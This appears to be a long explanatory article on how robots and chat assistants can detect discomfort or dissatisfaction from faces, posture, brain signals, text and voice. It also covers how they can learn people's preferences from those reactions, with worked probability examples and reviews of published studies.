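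People don't always answer honestly either. One participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong, and was relieved when it noticed by itself. Asking about the task is probably easier on people than asking, as iCub did, whether they want to keep talking to the robot. But someone who dislikes complaining may still say that everything is fine, and the adaptive threshold would then make the robot less sensitive while they were uneasy. If they keep reacting after saying that all is well, the robot would do better to give them more room than to keep asking or stop watching for their reactions.

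### How often an alarm is right

When discomfort is rare, most alarms are false, and the robot's response should depend on how many. Suppose a home robot checks a woman for discomfort in separate four-second windows, and she is uncomfortable in six of the 900 windows in an hour. The detector has a recall of 0.80 and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other windows.

It will then catch 6 × 0.80 = 4.8 of the uncomfortable windows and raise 894 × 0.05 = 44.7 false alarms. Precision is 4.8 ÷ (4.8 + 44.7), or about 10%, so about nine alarms in ten are false even though the detector classifies 95% of ordinary windows correctly. For half its alarms to be correct at the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

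These numbers are invented but not especially pessimistic. Trials in the pasta experiment lasted a little over a minute, so 0.61 false alarms per trial comes to roughly 30 an hour. In practice, alarms would also cluster, because one bout of laughter can fill several windows. Treating a run of alarms as a single event could reduce the robot's interruptions, but it wouldn't make each one more likely to be right.

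A movement check would help by raising the base rate. If the robot moves during a third of the hour, and the woman's discomfort occurs only while it is moving, it needs to consider only 300 windows. It would still catch 4.8 of the six uncomfortable ones, but false alarms would fall to 14.7 and precision would rise to about 25%. The gain would be smaller if false alarms were also concentrated in those moments, as they were at Johns Hopkins.

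### When a response is worth its cost

An alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten can still justify a response if the response does little harm. Let p be the probability that the person is really uncomfortable. If she isn't, responding does harm c, such as a delay or an annoying interruption. If she is, responding prevents harm L, after subtracting any harm from the response itself.

Responding therefore gains L with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average if

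pL > (1 − p)c

Adding pc to both sides gives p(L + c) > c, so the robot should respond if

p > c ÷ (c + L)

Suppose a designer scores annoyance and delay, and assigns a penalty of 20 to letting the discomfort continue, 1 to a needless short pause and 5 to a needless question. The robot should pause when the estimated probability of discomfort is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, and ask a question when it is above 5 ÷ 25, or 20%. At an estimated probability of 10%, it should therefore pause without asking.

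A pause doesn't reveal what was wrong, so the discomfort may return when the robot starts again. A question can avoid a larger loss because the answer lets the robot fix the problem. If both avoided the same loss, the robot would never have a reason to ask, because pausing is less disruptive. Suppose the question avoids a loss of 30. The robot should then choose the response with the higher value of pL − (1 − p)c. At a probability of 20%, that value is 3.2 for the pause and 2 for the question. At 35%, the values are about 6.4 and 7.3. They are equal at about 29%, so the robot should pause between 5% and 29% and ask above 29%.

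The Johns Hopkins robot always asked a question after it paused. Asking probably had little downside in that study, since people expected to talk to the robot and errors were common. In a living room, a robot may do better to pause for a second or two, watch what happens and ask only if the signs of discomfort continue.

The formula also shows how much the robot's decision depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the burden of an unnecessary question is 1 unit instead of 5, the robot should ask the woman when the probability of discomfort reaches 10%. If she is trying to sleep, the burden may be closer to 50. The probability has to be realistic too. Many classifiers produce scores between 0 and 1 that aren't probabilities, and one trained on equal numbers of comfortable and uncomfortable moments will greatly overestimate discomfort in a home where it is rare. A designer should check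 that about one in five of the moments the system rates at 20% are uncomfortable.

### Adding a second cue

Another sign of discomfort can lift a doubtful alarm over the threshold. Signs are easier to combine using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Before any alarm, the odds that the woman is uncomfortable in a given window are 6 to 894, or 0.0067. A facial alarm is 16 times as likely when she is uncomfortable as when she isn't (0.80 ÷ 0.05). Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 0.107, which is a probability of about 10%, as before.

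Suppose she also leans back, and that this is five times as likely when she is uncomfortable as when she is not. The odds of discomfort become 0.107 × 5 = 0.54, or a probability of about 35%. That is high enough to justify a question in either version of the example.

The multiplication is valid only if the lean adds new information, and it often adds less than it seems to. If a joke on television makes the woman laugh, her expression changes and she leans back, so both signs appear without any discomfort. Among the windows that have already produced a facial alarm, the lean might be only 1.5 times as likely when she is uncomfortable as when she isn't. The probability would then rise from 10% to only 14%, and the robot shouldn't ask.

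Cues from the same camera can also fail together. A hand in front of the face might cause errors in both the expression software and the software that estimates where she is looking. Consecutive windows are even less independent, since they often record the same smile. If a robot multiplied the odds by 16 for each window, its probability estimate would rise from less than 1% to 63% after two windows and 96% after three.

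Designers can avoid most of this by measuring cues in combination. They would sort the moments when facial cues triggered an alarm by whether the person was really uncomfortable, then compare how often people leaned in each group. The comparison needs a lot of data because real discomfort is rare. Adding cues without such a test can make a detector worse, as posture data did for the winning program in 2024.

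Cues with different sources of error should be more useful together. The tray's position is a cue that doesn't depend on the woman's face, and a tray near her chin makes discomfort more likely even before she reacts. Her own words are a better cue than either, which is another reason to ask her.

### Choosing a response

Besides pausing or asking a question, the robot could slow down, back away or abandon the task, depending on the situation.

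| Response | Where it helps | Where it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | The person needs more time to move or to see what is coming | The robot's goal is unclear, so a slower approach prolongs the doubt |
| Retreating | The robot or its load is too close | Someone is behind the robot, or the person is holding on to it |
| Pausing | The sign is weak and a short delay does no harm | The robot is blocking a doorway or holding a hot cup above someone |
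| Asking | The sign is fairly clear but its cause isn't | The person is concentrating, asleep or unable to answer |
| Stopping the task | The person has asked for it, or carrying on could hurt them | The person depends on the robot for support |

Slowing down is usually the easiest response to justify on weak evidence, because the robot continues its work and the person may not notice. Retreating is more conspicuous. If the woman only leaned back to make room for the tea, she may have to call the robot back. Many volunteers at Hertfordshire also disliked a robot moving behind them, so the robot should not retreat by circling behind her chair.

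People differ in how much initiative they want a robot to take after it finds a problem. In the Johns Hopkins interviews, nine people wanted the robot to take less initiative when the stakes were high, the repair was complicated or the task naturally involved them. Some suggested the robot ask for help or explain its plan before correcting anything. But when a task was too dangerous for a person to take part in, participants preferred the robot to handle it alone.

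A robot could try to predict what each person would want. Pioldi and colleagues asked people after each trial with the crash cart which responses they would have preferred, such as an apology with a clarification, step-by-step guidance or a call to a human colleague. They then trained a language model to suggest responses from the conversation and the type of failure. Its top five suggestions included at least one that the person had chosen in 76% of cases, but the F1 score was only 0.32, so the suggestions matched people's choices poorly overall. The model was also given the correct type of failure, which a robot would have to identify. For now, a robot that is unsure how to correct a failure would do better to offer two options and let the person choose.

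A sudden stop can be dangerous, though engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice. If a patient grimaces while a robot is lifting him out of bed, the robot can't just freeze with him in mid-air and may have to lower him slowly back onto the mattress. A two-legged robot may fall over if it stops halfway through a step. If a gripper has closed on someone's sleeve, holding still keeps them trapped.

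The tea can also be a hazard if the robot stops abruptly. If the robot is moving at 0.4 metres per second and stops within five centimetres, it slows at 1.6 metres per second squared, which tilts the surface of the tea by about nine degrees. Sloshing can tilt it further. Stopping over 20 centimetres takes one second and tilts the tea only about two degrees. This gentler stop is better if the woman's face is more than 20 centimetres from the tray.

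The designer can include such risks in the response threshold. Suppose that an abrupt stop has a 5% chance of causing a scald, which the designer rates as a loss of 200 units. That adds an expected loss of 10 to every abrupt stop, whether or not the alarm is correct. A needless stop now has an expected loss of 11 instead of 1, and a justified one avoids a loss of 10 instead of 20. The threshold rises from about 5% to 11 ÷ 21, or 52%. The robot should therefore slow smoothly in response to a weak sign and stop abruptly only when a collision is likely.

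Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a safe stop is at each stage of a task. For the patient lift, it may be setting the patient down on the bed or the chair, whichever is nearer. A robot can use the same plan when someone explicitly tells it to stop. If the woman says "stop", the robot should only work out how to stop without spilling the tea on her. It shouldn't estimate the probability that she is uncomfortable or weigh her words against the value of delivering the tea.

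## Learning lasting preferences from reactions

A robot that learns from reactions stops when someone leans back and also behaves differently on later visits. Suppose the tea robot moves its usual stopping point back by a millimetre after every alarm. The detector in the living-room example raised about 50 alarms an hour, 45 of them false, so the robot would retreat by about five centimetres an hour. After 20 hours it would be offering the tea from about a metre farther away, mostly because of false alarms.

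A better learner would compare alarm rates. Suppose the woman is uncomfortable in 5% of moments when the robot stands close and 1% when it stands back. The same detector would raise an alarm in about 9% of the close moments and 6% of the distant ones. Most alarms would still be false at both distances, but a thousand or so observations at each would make the difference fairly certain. Learning can therefore use a less accurate detector than halting can, provided that the detector's errors don't depend on the robot's distance.

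If a detector keeps making the same error, more data reinforces the wrong conclusion. For example, a user might smile whenever the robot comes close, and the detector might mistake her smile for a grimace. The robot would then learn to stay away and grow more confident with every visit that she wants distance. Once it kept its distance, it would also stop collecting the evidence that could reveal its mistake.

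### From faces to rewards

Earlier systems had learned from the faces of people who knew they were supposed to teach. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Bosch, was to the researchers' knowledge the first attempt to learn from people who had not been told to teach or react. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called reward. Facial expressions don't come with scores, so the method first trains a neural network to estimate scores from them, using a task whose scores the researchers know. It then uses the network where the scores are unknown.

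In the training task, Robotaxi, a small bus drove around an eight-by-eight grid. It earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched three rounds each, and their pay rose and fell with the bus's earnings. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. The bus switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave people plenty to react to. Tying pay to the bus's earnings gave every event a known monetary value without a questionnaire, but it didn't measure what anyone felt.

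Six of the researchers first tried to rank the three objects from best to worst themselves, by watching the faces next to a version of the game that disguised the objects. They scored 0.21 on average, on a scale where 1 is the right order, −1 is the reverse and guessing averages 0. Five of the six did better than guessing, but only one, who scored 0.57, did significantly better. The trained network also ranked the objects significantly better than chance, on new rounds with the same 17 people.

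Ten new people then watched one round each while the bus learned from their faces. It started by treating all six possible rankings of the objects as equally likely, updated these probabilities as people reacted, and drove according to the most likely ranking. It outscored a random driver in nine of the ten rounds. In seven rounds, it ended up favouring one of the two rankings that lead to good driving by putting passengers first. Random guessing would have picked one of these in about three rounds. Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to recruit unpaid friends and run the test at home, which they suspect weakened the results.

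For the second task, a robot arm sorted cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original 17 people watched seven short attempts each. The researchers adapted the network to rate only how positive a face looked, then averaged its ratings for each attempt across people. Ranking eight attempts by these averages matched the true order at 0.70 on the same scale. The network carried over to a new task, but the observers all came from the original group, and a home robot seldom has 14 observers to average over.

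Smiles were the most common gesture in many of the recordings but were a weak sign of whether an event was good or bad. Single gestures also barely distinguished losing $1 from losing $5. This second limitation matters more for learning than for halting, because a robot should change someone's routine only over something she minds a good deal.

### Which action caused the frown

A robot that learns from a frown has to work out which of its recent actions caused it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. One simple method spreads the blame over the last few seconds and gives most of it to actions that came before the frown by the typical reaction delay. In an invented example where that delay is 1.5 seconds, an action 1.5 seconds before the frown gets 0.6 of the blame, and actions 0.5 and 3 seconds before it get 0.2 each.

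| Robot's action | First visit: time before frown | Blame | Second visit: time before frown | Blame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | 3 s | 0.2 | 0.5 s | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Raises the tray | 1.5 s | 0.6 | 3 s | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Beeps | 0.5 s | 0.2 | 1.5 s | 0.6 | 0.8 |

After one visit, the tray seems the most likely cause of the woman's frown. After two, the tray and the beep seem equally likely. If the robot speeds up and beeps on a third visit but leaves the tray low, and she doesn't frown, that points strongly to the tray. A method that only assigns blame for frowns can't learn from this visit, because it doesn't treat her calm as evidence.

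The delays a robot should assume between events and reactions depend on the setting. In Robotaxi, most reactions began between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, and frowns typically came about 1.5 seconds after. People at the university coffee robot took almost 19 seconds on average to react, so a robot using Robotaxi's delays would have attributed their reactions to whatever it was doing by then. A reaction that comes before an event is a response to what the person sees coming, so the robot should attribute it to its plan.

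Robotaxi was also an easy case, because its events were distinct and usually several moves apart. When the EMPATHIC researchers tried to predict from faces whether each single move was a good one, their networks did no better than a program that always gave the average answer. They suspect that a face hardly changes between one move and the next, even when one is good and the other is bad. So there is some evidence that a robot can learn from faces which outcomes people like, but much less that it can learn which part of a smooth approach bothered someone.

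Sometimes a person's discomfort isn't caused by anything the robot did. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human–robot interaction at Yale, describes a woman playing a video game alongside an artificial partner. She looked confused and upset because she had just lost her first life in the game, but her reaction could be mistaken for a complaint about her partner.

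### Brain responses to errors

A faster signal would leave fewer actions that could have caused the reaction. When people notice a mistake, whether their own or someone else's, the brain produces a small change in voltage called an error-related potential. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, can usually detect it within half a second. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues at MIT and Boston University used this signal to correct a robot in the middle of a movement.

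A light showed a volunteer which of two objects a Baxter robot should reach for. Baxter moved its arm sideways towards one of them, the software analysed 0.8 seconds of EEG, and the arm switched to the other object if the software found an error response. Twelve people took part, but only four provided data for the version in which their brain signals controlled the robot. When the researchers later trained and tested the software on those four people's full recordings, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. Baxter's first choice was right in 70% of attempts, so it would have done better to ignore the brain signals. Part of the reason is that the researchers had set the software to miss few errors, even if that meant more false alarms.

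Baxter's mistakes in reading the volunteer produced the more promising result. When it switched away from the right object, or stuck with the wrong one, people produced a second error response, often much stronger than the first. In later analysis, the software recognised this response with 74% accuracy, and with 87% when Baxter's first choice had been correct (chance was 58% in both cases). A robot might therefore learn most by watching people just after it has changed its behaviour, when a wrong correction could provoke a clearer reaction than the original mistake. But these volunteers knew the robot was supposed to obey them, and someone who doesn't know that her lean changed the robot's behaviour may react less.

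Baxter corrected one choice at a time and learned nothing for the next attempt. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses error responses for lasting learning. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. Software estimated the probability p of an error response in a stretch of EEG and gave the arm a reward of 1 − p, so an estimate of 0.9 produced a reward of 0.1. This reward was dense, meaning the arm got feedback throughout the movement. The task's own reward was sparse, given only for success, with penalties for collisions.

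Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts when it received both the EEG reward and the task reward. It never succeeded with the task reward alone, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts with a hand-designed dense reward.

The EEG came from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment. Nobody watched the simulated arm, so some rule in the software had to decide when to replay an error response. That rule presumably already contained the judgement that a live observer would have to supply. This could explain why the rewards seemed useful even when they came from people whose responses the software classified only slightly better than chance. The study shows that an arm can learn from a noisy version of the right feedback, but not that a person's brain would provide that feedback for 150 attempts in a row. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from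 Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the same experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

### Treating a reaction as a choice

EMPATHIC learns from data what a face means. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) start from theory instead. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, they propose that a robot can interpret many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes imperfectly but with a tendency towards what she wants. The probability that she picks option c is

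P(c | r, C) = exp[β r(ψ(c))] ÷ Σ exp[β r(ψ(c′))]

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set C. The reward function r represents what she wants, and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c stands for. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option: at zero she picks at random, and at very high values she always picks the best. The robot observes her choice and works backwards to what she probably wants.

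Switching a robot off is a simple case. The woman can press the button, which stands for the robot staying where it is, or do nothing, which stands for the robot finishing its plan. Suppose the robot is about to carry the tray past her face. Finishing is worth −2 to her if she minds this and 1 if she doesn't, stopping is worth 0, and β is 2. She would press the button with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98, if she minds, and 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 0.12, if she doesn't. If the robot initially assigned a 10% probability to her minding, a press would raise it to 48%.

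Suppose she flinches instead. A flinch is a reflex, so she doesn't compare options before it happens. If the robot treated the flinch as a choice to stop it, the formula would give the same 48%. But if the tray jerks suddenly, she might flinch nine times in ten whether or not she minds the route, and the robot's estimate should then stay at 10%. Setting β to zero would also be wrong, because the robot would then learn nothing from any flinch. A safer approach is to stop modeling the flinch as a choice and measure how often people flinch when they object and when they don't, as a designer would for any other alarm.

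The theory suits some reactions better. Jeon and colleagues don't require people to be communicating. One of their examples is a row of shoes by a door, which shows that somebody cared enough to line them up. A slow lean is similar, since the woman chooses how far to move. They treat a push on a robot's arm as a choice among all possible pushes and adjust the rest of the robot's path to match. By analogy, a ten-centimetre lean could stand for a path that keeps the tray ten centimetres farther away. They interpret punishment as a preference for what the person had expected, drawing on evidence that people judge a robot against their expectations. This fits the woman's frown well when she asked for tea and got coffee.

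The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts. A robot that wrongly assumes she also saw a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts would conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case the paper considers, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst possible one and learns nearly the opposite of what she wants. Similarly, the woman in the armchair can't back away without getting up, and a robot that assumes she can will take her staying put as a sign that she likes having it close.

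### When silence counts as approval

In the switch-off example, doing nothing is also a choice, and under the formula it counts as strong evidence that the woman doesn't mind. One silent visit would cut the robot's estimate that she minds from 10% to 0.2%, and three would cut it to about one in a million. If she then pressed the stop button on the fourth visit, the robot would stop, but her earlier silence would far outweigh the command as evidence. The robot would remain more than 99.99% sure that she didn't mind and would take the same route the next day.

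The calculation assumes that she is always watching and always willing to object. Suppose instead that on half of her visits she would keep quiet whatever she felt, because she is reading or being polite. Three silent visits would then lower the estimate only to 1.7%, and a press would raise it again to about 13%. Even these figures give silence too much weight if she is polite by habit, because three silent visits would then be little better evidence than one.

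People sometimes keep quiet even when they could give feedback. In a study Candon described to AIhub, people played a video game beside a small robot, Nao, and could tell it whether it was helping well. They gave little feedback because they were busy playing. In the Yale correction study, too, some supervisors let a robot arm's failures pass, even though their only job was to watch it.

Jeon and colleagues make a related suggestion, that a robot learn from the type of feedback a person chooses, because someone who switches it off has decided against merely correcting it. This could make matters worse. If a woman leans back without saying "stop", the robot would infer that she thought leaning back was enough and record her objection as mild, when she may only be being polite. Until a designer has measured how often a particular person objects when she is uneasy, the robot should treat her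 silence as missing data.

### Combining reactions with explicit feedback

Candon first tried to learn preferences from reactions alone. In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences for Their Behavior* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 194 people played two rounds of Space Invaders online while their webcams filmed them. In one round an artificial partner helped early, while it still had enemies of its own to shoot, and in the other it helped late, after it had finished. The researchers tried to predict whether each player preferred early help, late help or neither.

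| Information available to the program | Best F1, averaged over the three answers |
|---|---|
| None (always predicts late help) | 0.25 |
| Survey answers | 0.52 |
| Survey answers and nonverbal behaviour | 0.56 |
| Survey answers, nonverbal behaviour and game events | 0.60 |

The improvement from nonverbal behaviour is small and may be partly an artefact. The researchers tried many ways of summarising the nonverbal data and reported the best score, which gave the larger sets of information more chances to score well by luck. They also tested facial data only in combination with survey answers, which included how much players liked their partner's behaviour, so the scores don't show how useful facial data would be alone. The further gain from game events is consistent with the example of the player who lost a life, since a program with data on what has just happened is more likely to identify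 whom a facial expression is about.

Candon told AIhub that she turned to combining implicit and explicit feedback because learning from implicit feedback alone had proved so hard. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. A person and a robot make a pizza together, and the person can press a button to approve or reject what the robot does. The robot also learns from the person's actions, though not yet from their face. If the person puts the cheese on last, the robot infers that they like cheese on top and brings the ingredients in that order. It infers nothing when the person doesn't press the button. In simulations, combining the two sources gave better estimates of people's preferences than using either alone, and tests with real users showed a similar trend.

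The method assumes that people want the same things from the robot as from themselves. That is plausible for the order of pizza toppings but not for comfort. The woman in the armchair lifts a hot cup to her face 20 times an evening, and a robot that learned from this would bring the tray too close to her.

Reactions may be more useful for deciding when to ask. Candon (2023) proposes this in *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents*, and the Johns Hopkins robot did something similar when it asked whether everything was going to plan. For lasting changes, the robot has to ask about the future. If it has seen the woman lean back on several evenings, it could ask, "Shall I put the tea on the side table from now on?" If she says yes, it can remember an explicit instruction and no longer needs to work out which of its actions made her lean. If she says no, it should keep its routine and still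 make room for her the next time she leans back.

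## Reading dissatisfaction in text and voice conversations

A chat assistant can detect dissatisfaction only from what people type and when they type it, while a voice assistant can also use the sound of their speech. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024), a paper on task-specific chatbots, lists obvious signs of frustration, such as swearing and complaints. It also lists less obvious signs, such as repeating a request, rejecting suggestions, staying in a long conversation that isn't solving the problem, and giving up.

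The quiet signs usually have innocent explanations too. Suppose the man writing to his landlord has moved out and wants his deposit back. The table covers an invented chat in which his first message was four sentences long.

| What the man does | Why he may be dissatisfied | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a page-long draft and writes "Can you just ask him for the deposit?" | The draft missed the point, so he is rephrasing his request | Seeing a draft helped him decide what he wanted |
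| Gets a second draft and writes "Only the deposit please" | He is having to repeat himself | The draft is nearly right and needs one more cut |
| Gets a third draft and writes "fine" | He has given up on getting a better one | He likes it, or he is typing on a phone |
| Learns that his lease may let the landlord keep part of the money, and writes "are you sure?" | He thinks the assistant is wrong | He believes it but doesn't like it, or he wants to see the clause |
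| Closes the chat | He has had enough | He has his letter |

A user's leaving is especially hard to interpret, because successful conversations end too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) mentions several signals that a chatbot company could train on, including whether people continue the conversation or come back the next day. It uses heart emojis instead, partly because their meaning is clear. But users rarely send hearts, and someone who leaves annoyed is unlikely to send one.

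Speech adds cues such as pauses, pitch, interruptions and sighs, but these are just as ambiguous. A person may pause because they are reluctant or because they are looking for a pill bottle. People raise their voices in noisy rooms, interrupt to agree, and sigh after climbing the stairs.

### Changes from one message to the next

Saito and colleagues relied on people's own reports of dissatisfaction. They scored each detection program by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 17.8%, the base rate, and the best programs reached about 33%.

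Even that modest score may depend little on the user's reaction. One of the best programs scored 33% given only the user's message and 32% given only the assistant's preceding answer, so it may have learned which answers tend to annoy people. Messages from the same conversation could also appear in both the training and the test data, which may have raised the scores.

The user's previous message was more promising. One program that looked for unusual messages improved from 20% to 33% when it also had that message. The dissatisfied messages that became easier to detect were short, averaging about ten words, and differed in style from the one before. Comparing the two messages is like comparing the woman's posture with her usual posture. The man's "fine" is informative mainly because he had been writing in full sentences.

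A program that looks for changes between messages will miss people who complain by repeating themselves. One dissatisfied user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more", in almost identical messages. Using the previous message also gave no clear advantage in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, although those samples had only 6 to 26 conversations each. In one Japanese conversation, the user told the assistant it had the wrong television programme and repeated which one they meant, but didn't mark the answer as dissatisfying.

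### Feedback in chat logs

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a New York University study, looks for feedback in two large collections of real conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare language models, and WildChat from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback could be praise or one of four negative types: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, or asking for missing information.

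Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat, and in 109 of the 111 messages from the fifth onwards. However, an earlier study had selected the LMSYS conversations because they contained feedback, and people who are happy with the first answer may not stay for a fifth message. Praise was rare, but the negative types include requests such as asking for a label on a chart, which someone can make without being unhappy.

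Finding this feedback automatically was much harder. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with examples, found only 36% of it, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Because feedback was so common, a program that flagged every message would have had about the same precision or better.

The researchers then tested whether feedback could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests at a time and trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on those answers. In one version, they also gave GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint about the original answer. The table shows the models' scores after training on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

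| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions but hurt on the harder ones, where Vicuna ended up worse than it started. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes follows the stated request less closely. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model, since that model's answers to random requests were enough to produce it.

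The researchers call the signal noisy for several reasons. A complaint may be about an earlier answer, and users want different things. In LMSYS, the requests that led to complaints were slightly worse written than average, so some complaints may have resulted from unclear requests. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in every sample, so they explained little. Praise was also unreliable, because some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request that it should have refused.

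### Training on what people write next

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on users' complaints, which are more common than praise, and doesn't need the praise. Of the nearly 89,000 WildChat conversations it used, GPT-4 had labelled 12% as containing dissatisfaction and 5% as containing satisfaction. When a user disliked an answer, the model in training writes a new one after seeing the whole conversation, including the complaint. The method then trains the model to prefer the new answer to the original, and repeats the process with the improved model.

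The training step, called direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(new) ÷ π₀(new)) − log(π(old) ÷ π₀(old))])

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy used for comparison, and β controls how strongly the two are tied together. The function σ(m) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the new answer and halves that of the old one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63, whether or not the new answer is better.

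The new answers seem to have been better on average. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, and the 14-billion-parameter version improved from 55.1 to 58.4. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares the model's answers with another model's, the smaller version's win rate rose from 38% to 47%. With a correction for answer length, it rose only from 40% to 43%, so part of the gain probably came from longer answers. Wang and colleagues found no increase in toxic answers or in successful attempts to get around the models' safety training.

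It is less clear that user dissatisfaction caused the gains. They were about as large on a second dataset, where GPT-4 had scored the answers and no user had complained. Leaving the complaint out when the model wrote its new answer also made little difference. The disliked answers came from older ChatGPT models, so Qwen may have improved partly by learning to avoid their style. A comparison with old answers that nobody had complained about would help settle this.

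The complaint matters much more to the method that Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, propose. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model says yes and adds that water is wet, and the user objects that one word was enough. The method shows the model this objection and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of one) of its original answer. Each token then gets a score:

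score = log(probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it)

If the comma after "yes" had a probability of 0.4 at first and 0.05 given the objection, its score is log(0.05 ÷ 0.4), or about −2.1, and training makes the comma less likely next time. The "yes" can keep its probability. This partly solves the credit assignment problem, because the method penalizes particular words instead of the whole answer. A rating for a whole conversation doesn't even identify which answer was the problem, as *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) points out.

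Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main tests, including from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. With 14,000 random conversations instead, these two gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and the score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell slightly. When the user's next message was unrelated to the answer, the scores used in training were close to zero, so a change of subject did little harm.

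The same method can adapt a model to one person. In a test where another language model played a user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. It also adapted quickly when the user's preferences flipped. A third-party test with real people would be more convincing, since a dissatisfied person may just say "fine" and move on.

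Neither method can learn much from people who stop without replying. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the filtered set ended after a single answer, and Kleine Buening and colleagues had to exclude them because there was no next message. Presumably some of those people were satisfied and others had given up.

### Errors in spoken conversation

The *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* tested detectors on about 16 hours of spoken conversation from 101 sessions with 42 people. Twenty-two talked with a social robot about surviving in a desert or about the death penalty. The other 20 used a voice assistant to diagnose an illness, plan a trip or discuss campus police.

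The coders labelled errors in two ways. They marked 414 moments when the system departed from its design, for example by interrupting or failing to respond, and 224 moments when a user seemed to be trying to correct it, usually by cutting in. The two sets of labels can differ because a system may frustrate someone while working as designed, and a user may not react to a malfunction.

An interruption can also express disagreement. The death penalty discussions produced 82 of the 224 user-side errors, compared with 27 for the sessions about campus police. Someone who interrupts a robot that is defending capital punishment may have understood it and disagree.

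The organisers' own program was tested on five people it hadn't trained on, using their faces, head movements, voices and words. It caught 40% of system-side errors with 163 false alarms, and 29% of user-side errors with 97 false alarms. The user-side result is consistent with 9 correct detections out of 31 errors. In that case, about one alarm in twelve was correct and the F1 would be 0.13, which matches one of the paper's tables but not the 0.29 in its text. The program's 97% accuracy on short windows of the user-side data mostly reflects how few of them contained an error.

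### Frustration in the voice

Many voice assistants turn speech into text before a language model processes it, which removes most of the pauses and all of the tone. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) examined this loss in real calls between eye patients and an automated clinical assistant. About 59% of the patients' turns were only one or two words long, compared with 13% in a standard collection of acted speech. Two patients answered similar questions with the same words, "Some of the time", but listeners judged only one of them to be frustrated.

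The researchers gave five language models either the transcript or the audio of 714 turns from 30 calls. From the transcript, each model detected only 3 or 4 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns. In a smaller test, adding the assistant's preceding question hardly helped.

Audio helped some models, but only when the prompt told them to listen to how the words were spoken. With that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 but also raised 77 false alarms. With a neutral prompt, it caught 4. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash caught only 4 even when told to listen, so a company that upgrades its model needs to test this again. A program trained on the calls had good overall accuracy but missed all 18 frustrated one-word turns in the 24 calls the researchers added later. Standard measurements of pitch and voice quality are unlikely to solve this problem, because most aren't reliable on half a second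 of speech.

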